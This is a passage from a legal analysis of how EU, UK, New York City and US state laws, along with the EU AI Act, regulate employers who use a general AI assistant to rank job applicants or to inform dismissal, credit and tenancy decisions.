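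EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, a paper from a European network of digital rights groups, objects that the first change turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Logically, both versions forbid the same decisions, because "not unless" and "only if" mean the same thing. The difference would matter in doubtful cases, because courts interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the ruling that Article 22 applies without anyone having to invoke it was based on the present wording.

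EDRi's second objection is that a company could build its service around automation and then cite that design as proof that automation is necessary. An employer that had dismissed its recruiters, for instance, could say that it now has no other way to sift applications. EDRi names recruitment and creditworthiness among the areas most exposed. It also fears that human intervention would become a formality. The Commission's text does not change the paragraph on safeguards, so this fear is about the effect of an increase in automated decisions.

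The Commission wanted greater legal certainty, and its concern is reasonable. A person could in principle take almost any decision, so the contract exception would almost never apply if that possibility alone defeated necessity. But the proposal removes the comparison with a human decision-maker entirely, when the test could instead have been whether using one was practicable.

The Council's first draft, of February 2026, dropped the rewrite, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the change. In April the Council brought back an amendment in a different form. According to its explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new version preserves the prohibition and leaves the three exceptions unchanged, while a recital clarifies the contract exception. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the "right not to be subject", and its recital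 explains that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also have taken it.

So the Council kept the prohibition in form but conceded much of its substance. A recital has less force than an article, but the Court of Justice sometimes refers to recitals in data protection cases, as Hoofnagle and colleagues note. Under the same recital, controllers should use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but the comparison does not include human alternatives, such as a manager reading the CVs.

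A *Joint Business Statement* (2026) by national employers' federations called the Council's June text as a whole "unacceptable" because it had moved so far from the Commission's aim of simplification.

The Council of the EU announced an agreed negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The text runs to 179 pages (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), and Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) describes its treatment of personal data, AI training and cookies but mentions no new change to Article 22, so the May compromise may well have survived.

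Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position too, which Rudl reports is due in February. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores amendments for their effect on privacy, counts more than 1,000 that members have tabled to the GDPR proposals. As of December 2026, the original Article 22 is still the law, and an employer who acts on the proposed wording is breaking it.

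### The British scheme

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its rules more than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. For most solely automated decisions, an employer no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It still needs an ordinary legal basis, such as its legitimate interests, and must provide the information and the means of challenge that the Act lists.

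The old restriction still applies where a significant decision rests wholly or partly on special category data. The employer then needs either explicit consent or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest. Because many CVs contain such data, the permissive rule may cover fewer recruitment decisions than it appears to.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision, which Article 22 did not, as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The same facts mattered in SCHUFA, a judgment that British courts may take into account but need not follow. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so the scope of the rules could change without a new Act.

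### The forty CVs

If the manager reads all forty CVs, forms a view, and uses the assistant's scores to catch anything missed, Article 22 does not apply in the EU and the new articles do not apply in Britain. The employer must still meet its ordinary duties to the applicants under data protection law, including telling them who receives their data.

Now suppose the manager rejects the bottom thirty without opening their files. The table shows how each set of rules would treat those rejections, assuming no special law authorises them and the applicants have not consented.

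| Rules | Thirty rejections that nobody reviewed |
|---|---|
| EU law in December 2026 | Unlawful. The manager could easily have read forty CVs, so automation was not necessary |
| The Commission's proposal | Possibly lawful. The employer must still show necessity, but the manager's ability to read the CVs would no longer defeat the claim |
| The Council's draft of May 2026 | Prohibited in principle, though the recital gives the employer much the same argument |
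| UK law since February 2026 | Lawful with the required information and means of challenge, unless special category data played a part |

An employer in Dublin cannot cure the breach by offering the thirty rejected applicants an appeal, because the law requires such safeguards in addition to a lawful exception. The manager would have to decide all thirty applications again, with the authority and willingness to reach a different result. In London, the appeal is part of what makes the rejections lawful, but only if the employer tells the applicants about it. A standard rejection email that doesn't mention the assistant would leave the employer in breach there too.

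## How much reliance on a machine New York City and US states allow

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when a machine in effect decides alone. The United States has no federal counterpart, so cities and states have written their own rules, many of which apply when the machine has much less influence. New York City's conditions apply when a score counts for more than any other factor in the decision. In Colorado, from January 2027, a score with more than a trivial effect may be enough. Illinois attaches duties to any use of AI in hiring. The laws the employer has to obey therefore depend partly on how closely the manager follows the assistant's ranking of the forty CVs.

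### What New York City's law covers

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines an "automated employment decision tool" as software that comes from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence and issues "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. The employer must also use that output "to substantially assist or replace" its own discretion. Because this last condition depends on how the employer uses the output, the law can cover the same software at one employer but not at another.

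The law applies to screening for jobs and promotions at any stage, so an employer cannot avoid it by leaving the final choice to a person. It does not apply to dismissals, or to searching a database for people who have not applied. It covers jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, and remote jobs attached to such an office. Employment agencies located in the city must also comply.

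The statute does not define "substantially assist or replace", so the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined it in a 2023 rule. A tool meets the definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person. The National Law Review concludes that the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the main or only factor in the decision.

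Such a narrow rule is easy to avoid. Suppose an employer gives an AI score 40% of the weight, experience 30% and a written test 30%. The law applies because the score outweighs each of the others. If the employer raises the test to 40% and cuts experience to 20%, the score only ties with the test, so the law no longer applies, even though the score's weight hasn't changed. Most managers never assign weights, so it may be impossible to tell afterwards what counted most.

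### The audit, the notice and the penalties

The bias audit must be no more than a year old when the employer uses the tool. Its main measure is the impact ratio, which compares the selection rates of different groups. Suppose a tool puts forward 100 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, well below the four-fifths rule's 0.8. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

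The auditor makes the same comparison between racial and ethnic groups, and between combinations of race and sex. The combinations can show disparities that do not appear in the broader categories. In one of the city's examples, women have an impact ratio of 0.979 compared with men, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.789 compared with White men. The required calculations do not include age or disability.

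Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish these figures, but it does not set a passing score. According to the city's guidance, the law does not require any specific action if an audit suggests a disparate impact. In another of the guidance's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result, keep using the tool and comply with Local Law 144. It would still have to obey discrimination law, and a rejected applicant could use the published result as evidence against it. That gives an employer with a poor result a good reason to decide that its tool falls outside Local Law 144.

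The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the city's rule does not require the employer to provide one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and for each other violation on the same day. The penalty for each later violation is $500 to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is each failure to notify a candidate. If all forty applicants lived in the city, and the manager had no audit and gave no notices, the maximum penalty for the first day would be $20,500, counting one missed notice per person.

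### Whether a chatbot's ranking needs an audit

If the manager asks for a ranking and rejects the bottom thirty applicants unread, Local Law 144 very probably applies. The city's rule lists ranking candidates as a form of simplified output, and the manager relied on nothing else to reject them. Considering the other ten carefully does not change this, because the law covers screening. The definition also does not require the software to have been sold for hiring.

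An employer could argue that a language model falls outside the city's definition. The definition requires a computer to at least partly identify the inputs and their relative importance "in order to improve the accuracy" of the prediction or classification, and a language model's training improved its predictions of text, not of who would make a good employee. But when the assistant ranks the CVs, the model does determine which details matter and how much. The department also says it revised the definition to widen its scope, so it would be surprising if the definition excluded the most widely used form of AI. The city's official guidance does not mention chatbots.

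An employer may be using a covered tool even if it asks the assistant only for a table of qualifications, with no scores. The rule exempts tools that only transcribe or translate text, but it counts "assigning a skill or trait to a candidate" as simplified output. For example, the assistant may be covered if it marks whether each applicant has payroll experience and the manager rejects everyone marked "no".

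The city's rule is harder to apply to a manager who reads every CV and uses the scores as a check. If the manager favours an applicant but drops her because the assistant scored her 52, the manager has used the score to overrule a human conclusion, which is the third situation in the rule. If the manager rereads the CV because of the low score and finds a real problem, the decision is based on the CV. An outsider would struggle to tell which happened.

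An employer could in principle have the ranking audited first. The rule lets a first-time user rely on an audit that uses test data, and the city requires almost nothing of that data beyond an explanation of its source. The employer could fix the prompt's wording and the model version, collect several hundred CVs from people who have stated their sex and race, and pay an outside auditor to run them. The auditor cannot guess sex or race from names, because the city bars inferred data. The rule also excludes anyone involved in using or developing the tool from acting as auditor, so the manager and the AI company could not do the audit, and asking the assistant to check its own ranking for bias would not count as one.

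The forty CVs are too few to test reliably. Suppose 22 applicants are men and 18 are women, and the assistant shortlists seven men and three women. The impact ratio for women is 0.52. Replacing one man on the shortlist with a woman raises it to 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule.

It is also unclear what an auditor would audit. Because the prompt affects the ranking, an audit of the same model with somebody else's prompt would reveal little about this manager's results. The city's rule does not address whether rewording a prompt creates a new tool. A large employer that settled on one prompt for thousands of applications could reasonably pay for an audit, publish the result and wait the ten business days, but a manager filling one vacancy would finish sooner by reading the CVs.

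### How employers and the city have responded

Early compliance was hard to measure. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, describes how 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Some of the other employers may not have used a covered tool, and others may have decided that their software had too little influence on decisions to be covered. Employers make that judgment themselves and do not have to publish it, so a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

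In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

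Those 32 companies were drawn from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified them as having published audits. The potential violations were therefore among employers that had at least tried to comply. The review did not measure how many others should have published an audit and did not. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

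The city relied mostly on complaints, which were very rare. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's general helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, closer reviews of bias audits and more use of the city's technical experts. But it refused to look into why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The law firm DLA Piper warned employers in January 2026 to expect stricter enforcement. Its forecast was based on the department's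 promises, which would do little to uncover employers that rank applicants with a chatbot without telling them, since applicants who do not know about the ranking will not complain.

### From sole reliance to any use

The table lists New York City's law and the main state laws, ordered roughly by how much the employer must rely on the machine before a duty arises. California's SB 947 appears twice because it has two thresholds.

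| Law | Reliance that triggers it | Decisions covered | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 947, upper threshold | Sole reliance | Discipline and termination | The employer may not decide this way | 1 July 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | The technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Employment, lending, housing and some others | Notice, access to information and, with exceptions, an opt-out | 1 January 2027 |
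| California SB 947, lower threshold | Primary reliance | Discipline and termination | Human corroboration and a written notice | 1 July 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The output is the only or weightiest factor, or overrules another conclusion | Screening for jobs and promotions | Bias audit, publication and notice | 1 January 2023, enforced from 5 July 2023 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Employment, lending, housing and some others | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | 1 January 2027 |
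| California civil rights rules | The system makes or facilitates a decision | Employment | No unlawful discrimination; four years of records | 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Any use for a listed purpose | Employment | Notice; no discriminatory effect | 1 January 2026 |

The laws that apply to even the lightest use of AI generally require the least. Every employer is already prohibited from discriminating, so explicitly extending that prohibition to any use of AI adds little to their duties. Colorado is the main exception, because its law has a low threshold but imposes several substantial duties.

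### California's limits on dismissal by software

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office had said in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) that it would be the first such law in the country. The law does not cover hiring, so it would not affect the forty CVs. An earlier bill, SB 7, covered hiring, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Labor Code to regulate automated decision systems in employment*, but the governor vetoed it in 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026).

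Suppose a manager pastes an employee's emails and sales figures into a general assistant and asks whether to dismiss her. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) covers any AI process that issues a score, classification or recommendation used to assist or replace human discretion, so a "yes" from the assistant should be covered. The employer may not rely solely on that answer to discipline or dismiss her.

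If the employer relies "primarily" on the output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the evidence does not support the output, or the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision. When an employee loses her job in this way, the employer must give her a separate written notice that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. She can also ask for a description of her data that the system used.

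SB 947 does not define "primarily", and its test for corroboration is fairly weak. The reviewer may use the same data that the assistant used, and the bill does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the manager who asked the question. That manager may already have been persuaded by the assistant's case for dismissal and may accept it again on review.

The burden of proof could make up for some of this. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The first would be hard to prove if a chat history showed the manager asking whether to dismiss the employee, receiving a "yes" and then asking for a termination letter.

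The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version would also have let workers sue for damages. Unionised workplaces can opt out through a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

Some of SB 947's prohibitions apply no matter how little the employer relies on the output. An employer may not use an automated system to infer an employee's protected characteristics, such as religion or disability. It also may not use one to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against them. A manager who asked an AI assistant which employees seemed likely to file a complaint, and then cut their hours, would break the law even if the manager had considered the decision carefully.

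### California's privacy regulations

California's regulations on automated decision-making under its consumer privacy law cover a wider range of decisions, including lending and housing, but apply only when reliance on the machine is much heavier. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, they cover technology that substantially or completely replaces human decision-making. The regulations define substantial replacement as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

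These regulations would therefore apply if a manager glanced down the list of scores and approved it, but not if the manager read all forty CVs along with the scores, even if the scores weighed heavily in the decision. Where the regulations apply, a covered employer must notify applicants before using the technology, explain on request how it reached a result, and let them opt out unless an exception applies. One exception covers hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job, provided that they work as intended and do not discriminate unlawfully. An employer using an untested prompt would have little evidence that it meets either condition.

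The regulations apply only to businesses that the privacy law covers (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). These are mainly companies that have annual revenue above roughly $26 million or deal in large amounts of personal data. A landlord with one flat and six applications is too small to be covered. The loan officer's employer may be large enough, but the privacy law exempts data already subject to the federal law on financial privacy, which leaves out many loan files.

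### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a much more ambitious AI law in 2024, which would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on the developers and users of "high-risk" systems, but it never took effect. The state postponed the start date from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and in May 2026 replaced the law with one built around disclosure. The new Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

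The Act covers technology that "materially influences" decisions in areas including employment, lending and the lease or purchase of a home. The output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Unlike California's privacy regulations, the Act does not automatically exclude a decision because a human was involved. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that an employer might still argue that there was no material influence if a person reviewed every output alongside the underlying information and exercised independent judgment.

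Before using the assistant on the forty CVs, the employer would have to give notice, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of the decision, it would have to tell each of the thirty rejected applicants what part the assistant played and how to request further information, including the assistant's name and version number. Few managers who paste CVs into a chat window record the version. The applicants could then ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate data, and for a human to reconsider the decision as far as that is commercially reasonable. The employer would also have to keep records for three years.

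The Act excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A related exclusion applies only if the system produces no score, ranking or recommendation that materially influences the outcome. The manager could therefore probably ask for a summary of each CV without triggering the Act, but not for a score out of 100 that determines who gets an interview.

Another exclusion covers technology that gives consumers information or recommendations in natural language, which seems to describe a general assistant. It applies only if nobody marketed, configured or "intended" the technology for use in a consequential decision and a usage policy prohibits using its content in one. The manager intends to use the assistant for such a decision, so the exclusion should not apply. An employer might argue that only the supplier's intention matters, because words like "marketed"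 refer to suppliers. But then an employer could break the assistant's usage policy and still rely on that policy to avoid the Act.

The employer bears most of the responsibility. A developer must supply documentation about its system only if it marketed, configured or licensed the system for consequential decisions. An AI company that has done none of these doesn't have to tell the employer how its assistant performs at hiring.

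The state has not yet decided how much influence is "material". Byte Back describes two tests that the Attorney General proposed in August 2026. Suppose the manager looks at the scores, reads all forty CVs and rejects the thirty people with the lowest scores. Under the first test, an output is minimal only if its effect was trivial. This test considers whether the manager saw the output before deciding and whether the decision matched it. Both facts would count against this manager, although reading the CVs would help. Under the second test, an output is minimal if it was not a substantial factor. This test considers whether the manager analysed other information, understood the subject and had the authority to decide differently. This manager could meet the second test more easily, and Byte Back also considers it the easier test for employers.

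A revised draft followed on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that parts of the draft still went beyond the statute. He asked the state to narrow the circumstances in which it would presume material influence, and asked for at least a year's delay. The Attorney General's office had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

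A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI creates further doubt because it could delay the new Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement was already suspended. Employers should still plan for the Act to start on 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives that date and mentions no suspension, and Zweifel-Keegan gave the same date on 20 November.

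Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act's disclosure and review duties. Until 2030, the office must generally give an offender 60 days to correct a violation it considers correctable, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC criticises the Act for exempting so many industries and for not letting people sue companies that violate their rights under it.

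### Laws that apply to any use

Illinois law applies regardless of how much an employer relies on AI. House Bill 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act to cover AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and the terms of employment. An employer that uses AI for any of these purposes must give notice, and it breaks the law if the AI has a discriminatory effect. The employer also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. The forty CVs probably show home addresses, so a manager who tells the assistant to favour people living near the office should check whom that excludes.

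It is safer to notify job applicants as well as employees. The notice provision refers to "an employee", so one could argue that applicants are not entitled to notice. But the provision also covers AI used for recruitment and hiring, and a notice about recruitment would serve little purpose if applicants never received it.

California's civil rights rules on automated employment decisions are almost as broad. They took effect on 1 October 2025 and apply to any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The employer is liable for unlawful discrimination through such a system, and a court may consider whether the employer tested it for bias.

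The rules also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years. The chat in which the assistant scored the forty CVs would probably count as such data. If the manager used a personal account, the employer may have no copy of the chat, and the manager could delete the original.

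## General assistants and high-risk uses under the EU AI Act

Under most of the American laws, the employer's duties depend on how closely the manager follows the assistant's ranking. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, starts with the purpose for which a company supplied the system. This works well for a tool sold for recruitment. A general assistant has no single purpose, so it is much harder to tell whether the Act's recruitment rules cover it and, if they do, whether the AI company or the employer has to comply. The EU has postponed those rules until December 2027, but other parts of the Act already apply.

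### Classification by intended purpose

The Act distinguishes between a provider, who develops an AI system or has one developed and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, who uses the system at work. For the forty CVs, the AI company starts out as the provider and the employer as the deployer.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Apart from safety-related products, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The intended purpose is "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as the provider specifies it in instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The provider must therefore classify the system before putting it on the market, and so before any manager has used it to assess a CV.

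Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so adding a human reviewer does not make a high-risk system low-risk. If a manager reads all forty CVs and uses the scores only as a check, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, but a system meant for scoring applicants is still high-risk under the AI Act. The Act permits such a system if it meets certain requirements, including human oversight.

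### Employment, credit and the gap in housing

Annex III has two entries on employment. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, in particular placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers decisions on the terms of work, promotion and termination, as well as allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits and monitoring performance. The European Commission interprets "decisions" to include those a person formally makes while relying significantly on the system. Asking an assistant whether to dismiss an employee would therefore be a high-risk use if the manager relied significantly on the answer.

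The same capability can fall outside point 4(a) when an applicant uses it. The draft guidelines exclude a system that helps applicants tailor their CVs to a vacancy, because the applicant controls its use. Some of the forty applicants may have used the same assistant that later ranks them, but only the ranking would be a high-risk use.

Point 5(b) covers evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit scores, except to detect financial fraud. It applies if the loan officer's risky-looking borrowers are consumers applying for ordinary loans. The draft guidelines exclude cases where the borrowers already have their loans and the bank is only monitoring its exposure for internal prudential purposes. They also exclude loans to companies and loans for non-essential purposes such as travel.

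Annex III does not list ordinary private renting as a high-risk use. Point 5(a) covers eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including social housing, but only when a public authority or someone acting for it uses the system. A city's use of AI to rank applicants for social housing is therefore high-risk, while a private landlord's use of it to choose a tenant may not be.

The entry on credit closes part of this gap. The Commission describes creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for services or credit, and it includes scores that determine access to housing. If a landlord asks an assistant which of six applicants will reliably pay the rent, the use is probably high-risk. It probably isn't if the landlord asks which of them would "fit in", although that question leaves much more room for prejudice.

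### Summarising CVs and ranking them

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that falls under an Annex III entry but does not materially influence decisions. The system must be intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
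- prepare for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, in the GDPR's sense of the word, never qualifies.

Ranking the forty CVs meets neither condition. A score or rank influences the decision too much to be procedural or preparatory, and the assistant has to evaluate each applicant to produce it, which is profiling.

Summaries are harder to classify. The draft guidelines exempt a system that organises information from CVs into a searchable database. They also exempt one that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. A factual summary of each CV should also be exempt if the manager still consults the CVs. But an assistant that describes one applicant as "less experienced" has begun to evaluate them, and it may add such a phrase without being asked.

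The table applies the draft guidelines to requests a manager might make about the vacancy.

| Request to the assistant | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| List each applicant's qualifications in a searchable table | Exempt |
| Summarise each CV without judging it | Exempt if the manager reviews the relevant parts of the CVs |
| Schedule the interviews | Exempt |
| Write a job description from qualifications the manager has chosen | Exempt |
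| Choose the necessary qualifications from a brief description of the job | High-risk |
| Score or rank the CVs | High-risk |
| Replace the manager's finished shortlist with a different one | High-risk |

The treatment of job descriptions is surprising, since asking an assistant to write an advertisement for a bookkeeper is routine. The Commission is concerned that the stated qualifications influence who gets the job, and that a system drawing on biased past recruitment could disadvantage some groups. Its draft also allows that systems for writing job descriptions may fall outside the entry if they have no real effect on anyone's prospects. It would be sensible to apply this when a manager asks for a first draft and then edits it.

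The case of the manager who gets a table of qualifications from an assistant and then hides everyone without a degree falls between two of the Commission's examples. Sorting degrees into standard categories is preparatory, but producing "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" is high-risk. The manager applied the filter, which favours an exemption, but the assistant's table determined whom the filter removed. The Commission also treats AI components that together influence a decision as one system, including the linked actions of an AI agent, so an employer could not avoid the rules by having one agent extract the qualifications and another score them.

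The exemption is for providers, who must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market and register it in an EU database. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the Commission tried and failed to abolish this registration requirement. A manager cannot claim the exemption separately for each prompt, but the exemption does indicate which requests leave the assistant outside the high-risk category.

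### How an employer can become the provider

Suppose an AI company sells its assistant for general office work and clearly excludes recruitment. The assistant is not high-risk, so the company has none of the duties of providers of high-risk systems. A manager then asks it to score forty CVs, a use listed in Annex III.

Under Article 25(1)(c) of the amended Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a system if it modifies the system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This rule expressly includes general-purpose systems. The AI company then stops being the provider "of that specific AI system".

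The employer would take on the duties in Article 16. It would have to run a risk management system, write technical documentation, ensure that the system is accurate and keeps logs, carry out a conformity assessment and register the result. A software company that builds a recruitment product on someone else's model could plan for this, but an employer filling one vacancy could not realistically do it, because it doesn't know how the AI company trained the model and cannot stop that company from changing it.

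Article 25 partly addresses the problem by requiring the original provider to help the new one. Amendments made in July 2026 specify that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. But the original provider does not have to give this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not become high-risk. By excluding recruitment, the AI company could therefore make the employer the provider and also deprive it of the help it would need.

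It is debatable whether a single prompt modifies the intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose as the use the provider specifies, so a customer who ignores the specification arguably misuses the system without changing its purpose. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside the intended purpose. On this reading, the assistant never becomes high-risk, and neither company has to meet the Act's requirements for systems that rank CVs.

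On the opposing reading, an employer changes the system's purpose by putting it to a new use at work. This better fits the aim of protecting applicants, but it would impose a manufacturer's duties on someone who typed one sentence. A court might distinguish between an isolated prompt and a screening assistant that an employer sets up with standing instructions for all its recruiters. The screening assistant is much more like a new system with its own purpose.

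CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to identify. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may address whether ordinary use can change a system's purpose.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses principles including control, foreseeability and benefit to analyse how duties are divided. These principles leave it unclear who the provider is for the forty CVs. The employer controls the prompt and gets the shortlist. The AI company controls the model, earns money from its use and can foresee that managers will use it for hiring, since managers report doing so in surveys.

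### Whether a usage policy keeps the AI company outside

An AI company could try to avoid the high-risk rules by excluding recruitment in its usage policy, the contractual rules on how customers may use its products. Recital 85 of the Act gives this strategy some support. Under the recital, general-purpose AI systems may be used as high-risk systems by themselves, and their providers should cooperate with the providers of high-risk systems. This implies that the two can be different companies. If the mere ability to rank CVs made an assistant high-risk, Article 25(1)(c) would have little effect on general-purpose systems.

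The European Commission's draft guidelines make AI companies responsible for excluding high-risk uses. If a company presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude these uses, the Commission will treat them as part of the system's intended purpose, especially when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as CV ranking is.

An exclusion in the terms of service is also not enough if the company's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes the use. The law firm Freshfields summarises the draft as saying that excluding a use in the terms does not avoid high-risk classification. That is true if the company contradicts the exclusion elsewhere, but under the draft an exclusion could be enough if it is clear, concrete and consistent across all the company's materials.

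The exclusion must also cover the right uses. Suppose a company's policy allows its assistant to score job applicants as long as a person reviews the results. The review may be a sensible safeguard, but scoring applicants is a use listed in Annex III, and human involvement does not change its classification as high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, the company would have included a high-risk use in its system's intended purpose.

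The table shows who would be the provider when the manager ranks the forty CVs, once the high-risk rules apply.

| The AI company's position on recruitment | Provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Excludes it clearly and consistently everywhere | The employer, if its use changes the intended purpose; otherwise nobody |
| Offers the assistant for any office task, with no exclusion | The AI company |
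| Excludes it in the terms but demonstrates CV ranking in advertisements | The AI company |
| Permits CV scoring with human review | The AI company |

Applicants may therefore have the least protection under the Act when the AI company has the strictest policy. If the assistant never became high-risk, nobody has the duties of a provider or deployer of a high-risk system.

The draft's approach to providers that don't mention a high-risk use is open to challenge. The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider has specified, and a company that never mentions recruitment has not obviously specified it. Inferring intention from capability also makes it harder to distinguish intended use from foreseeable misuse. The Commission has a stronger case against a company that advertises its assistant for every task at work, because hiring is one of those tasks.

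The guidelines are still a draft, and the final version won't be binding because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026. The checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still refers to the draft.

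The Commission's view will matter in practice anyway. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive authority to supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all such systems. An employer that became the provider of a system built on another company's model would generally answer to a national authority instead.

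### Deployers' duties and the right to an explanation

If the AI company is the provider, the employer has the lighter duties of a deployer. Article 26 requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and, as far as it controls the input data, such as CVs, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

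The employer must tell the forty applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Before using one on its existing staff, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Under Article 27, lenders must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it to evaluate people's creditworthiness.

Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

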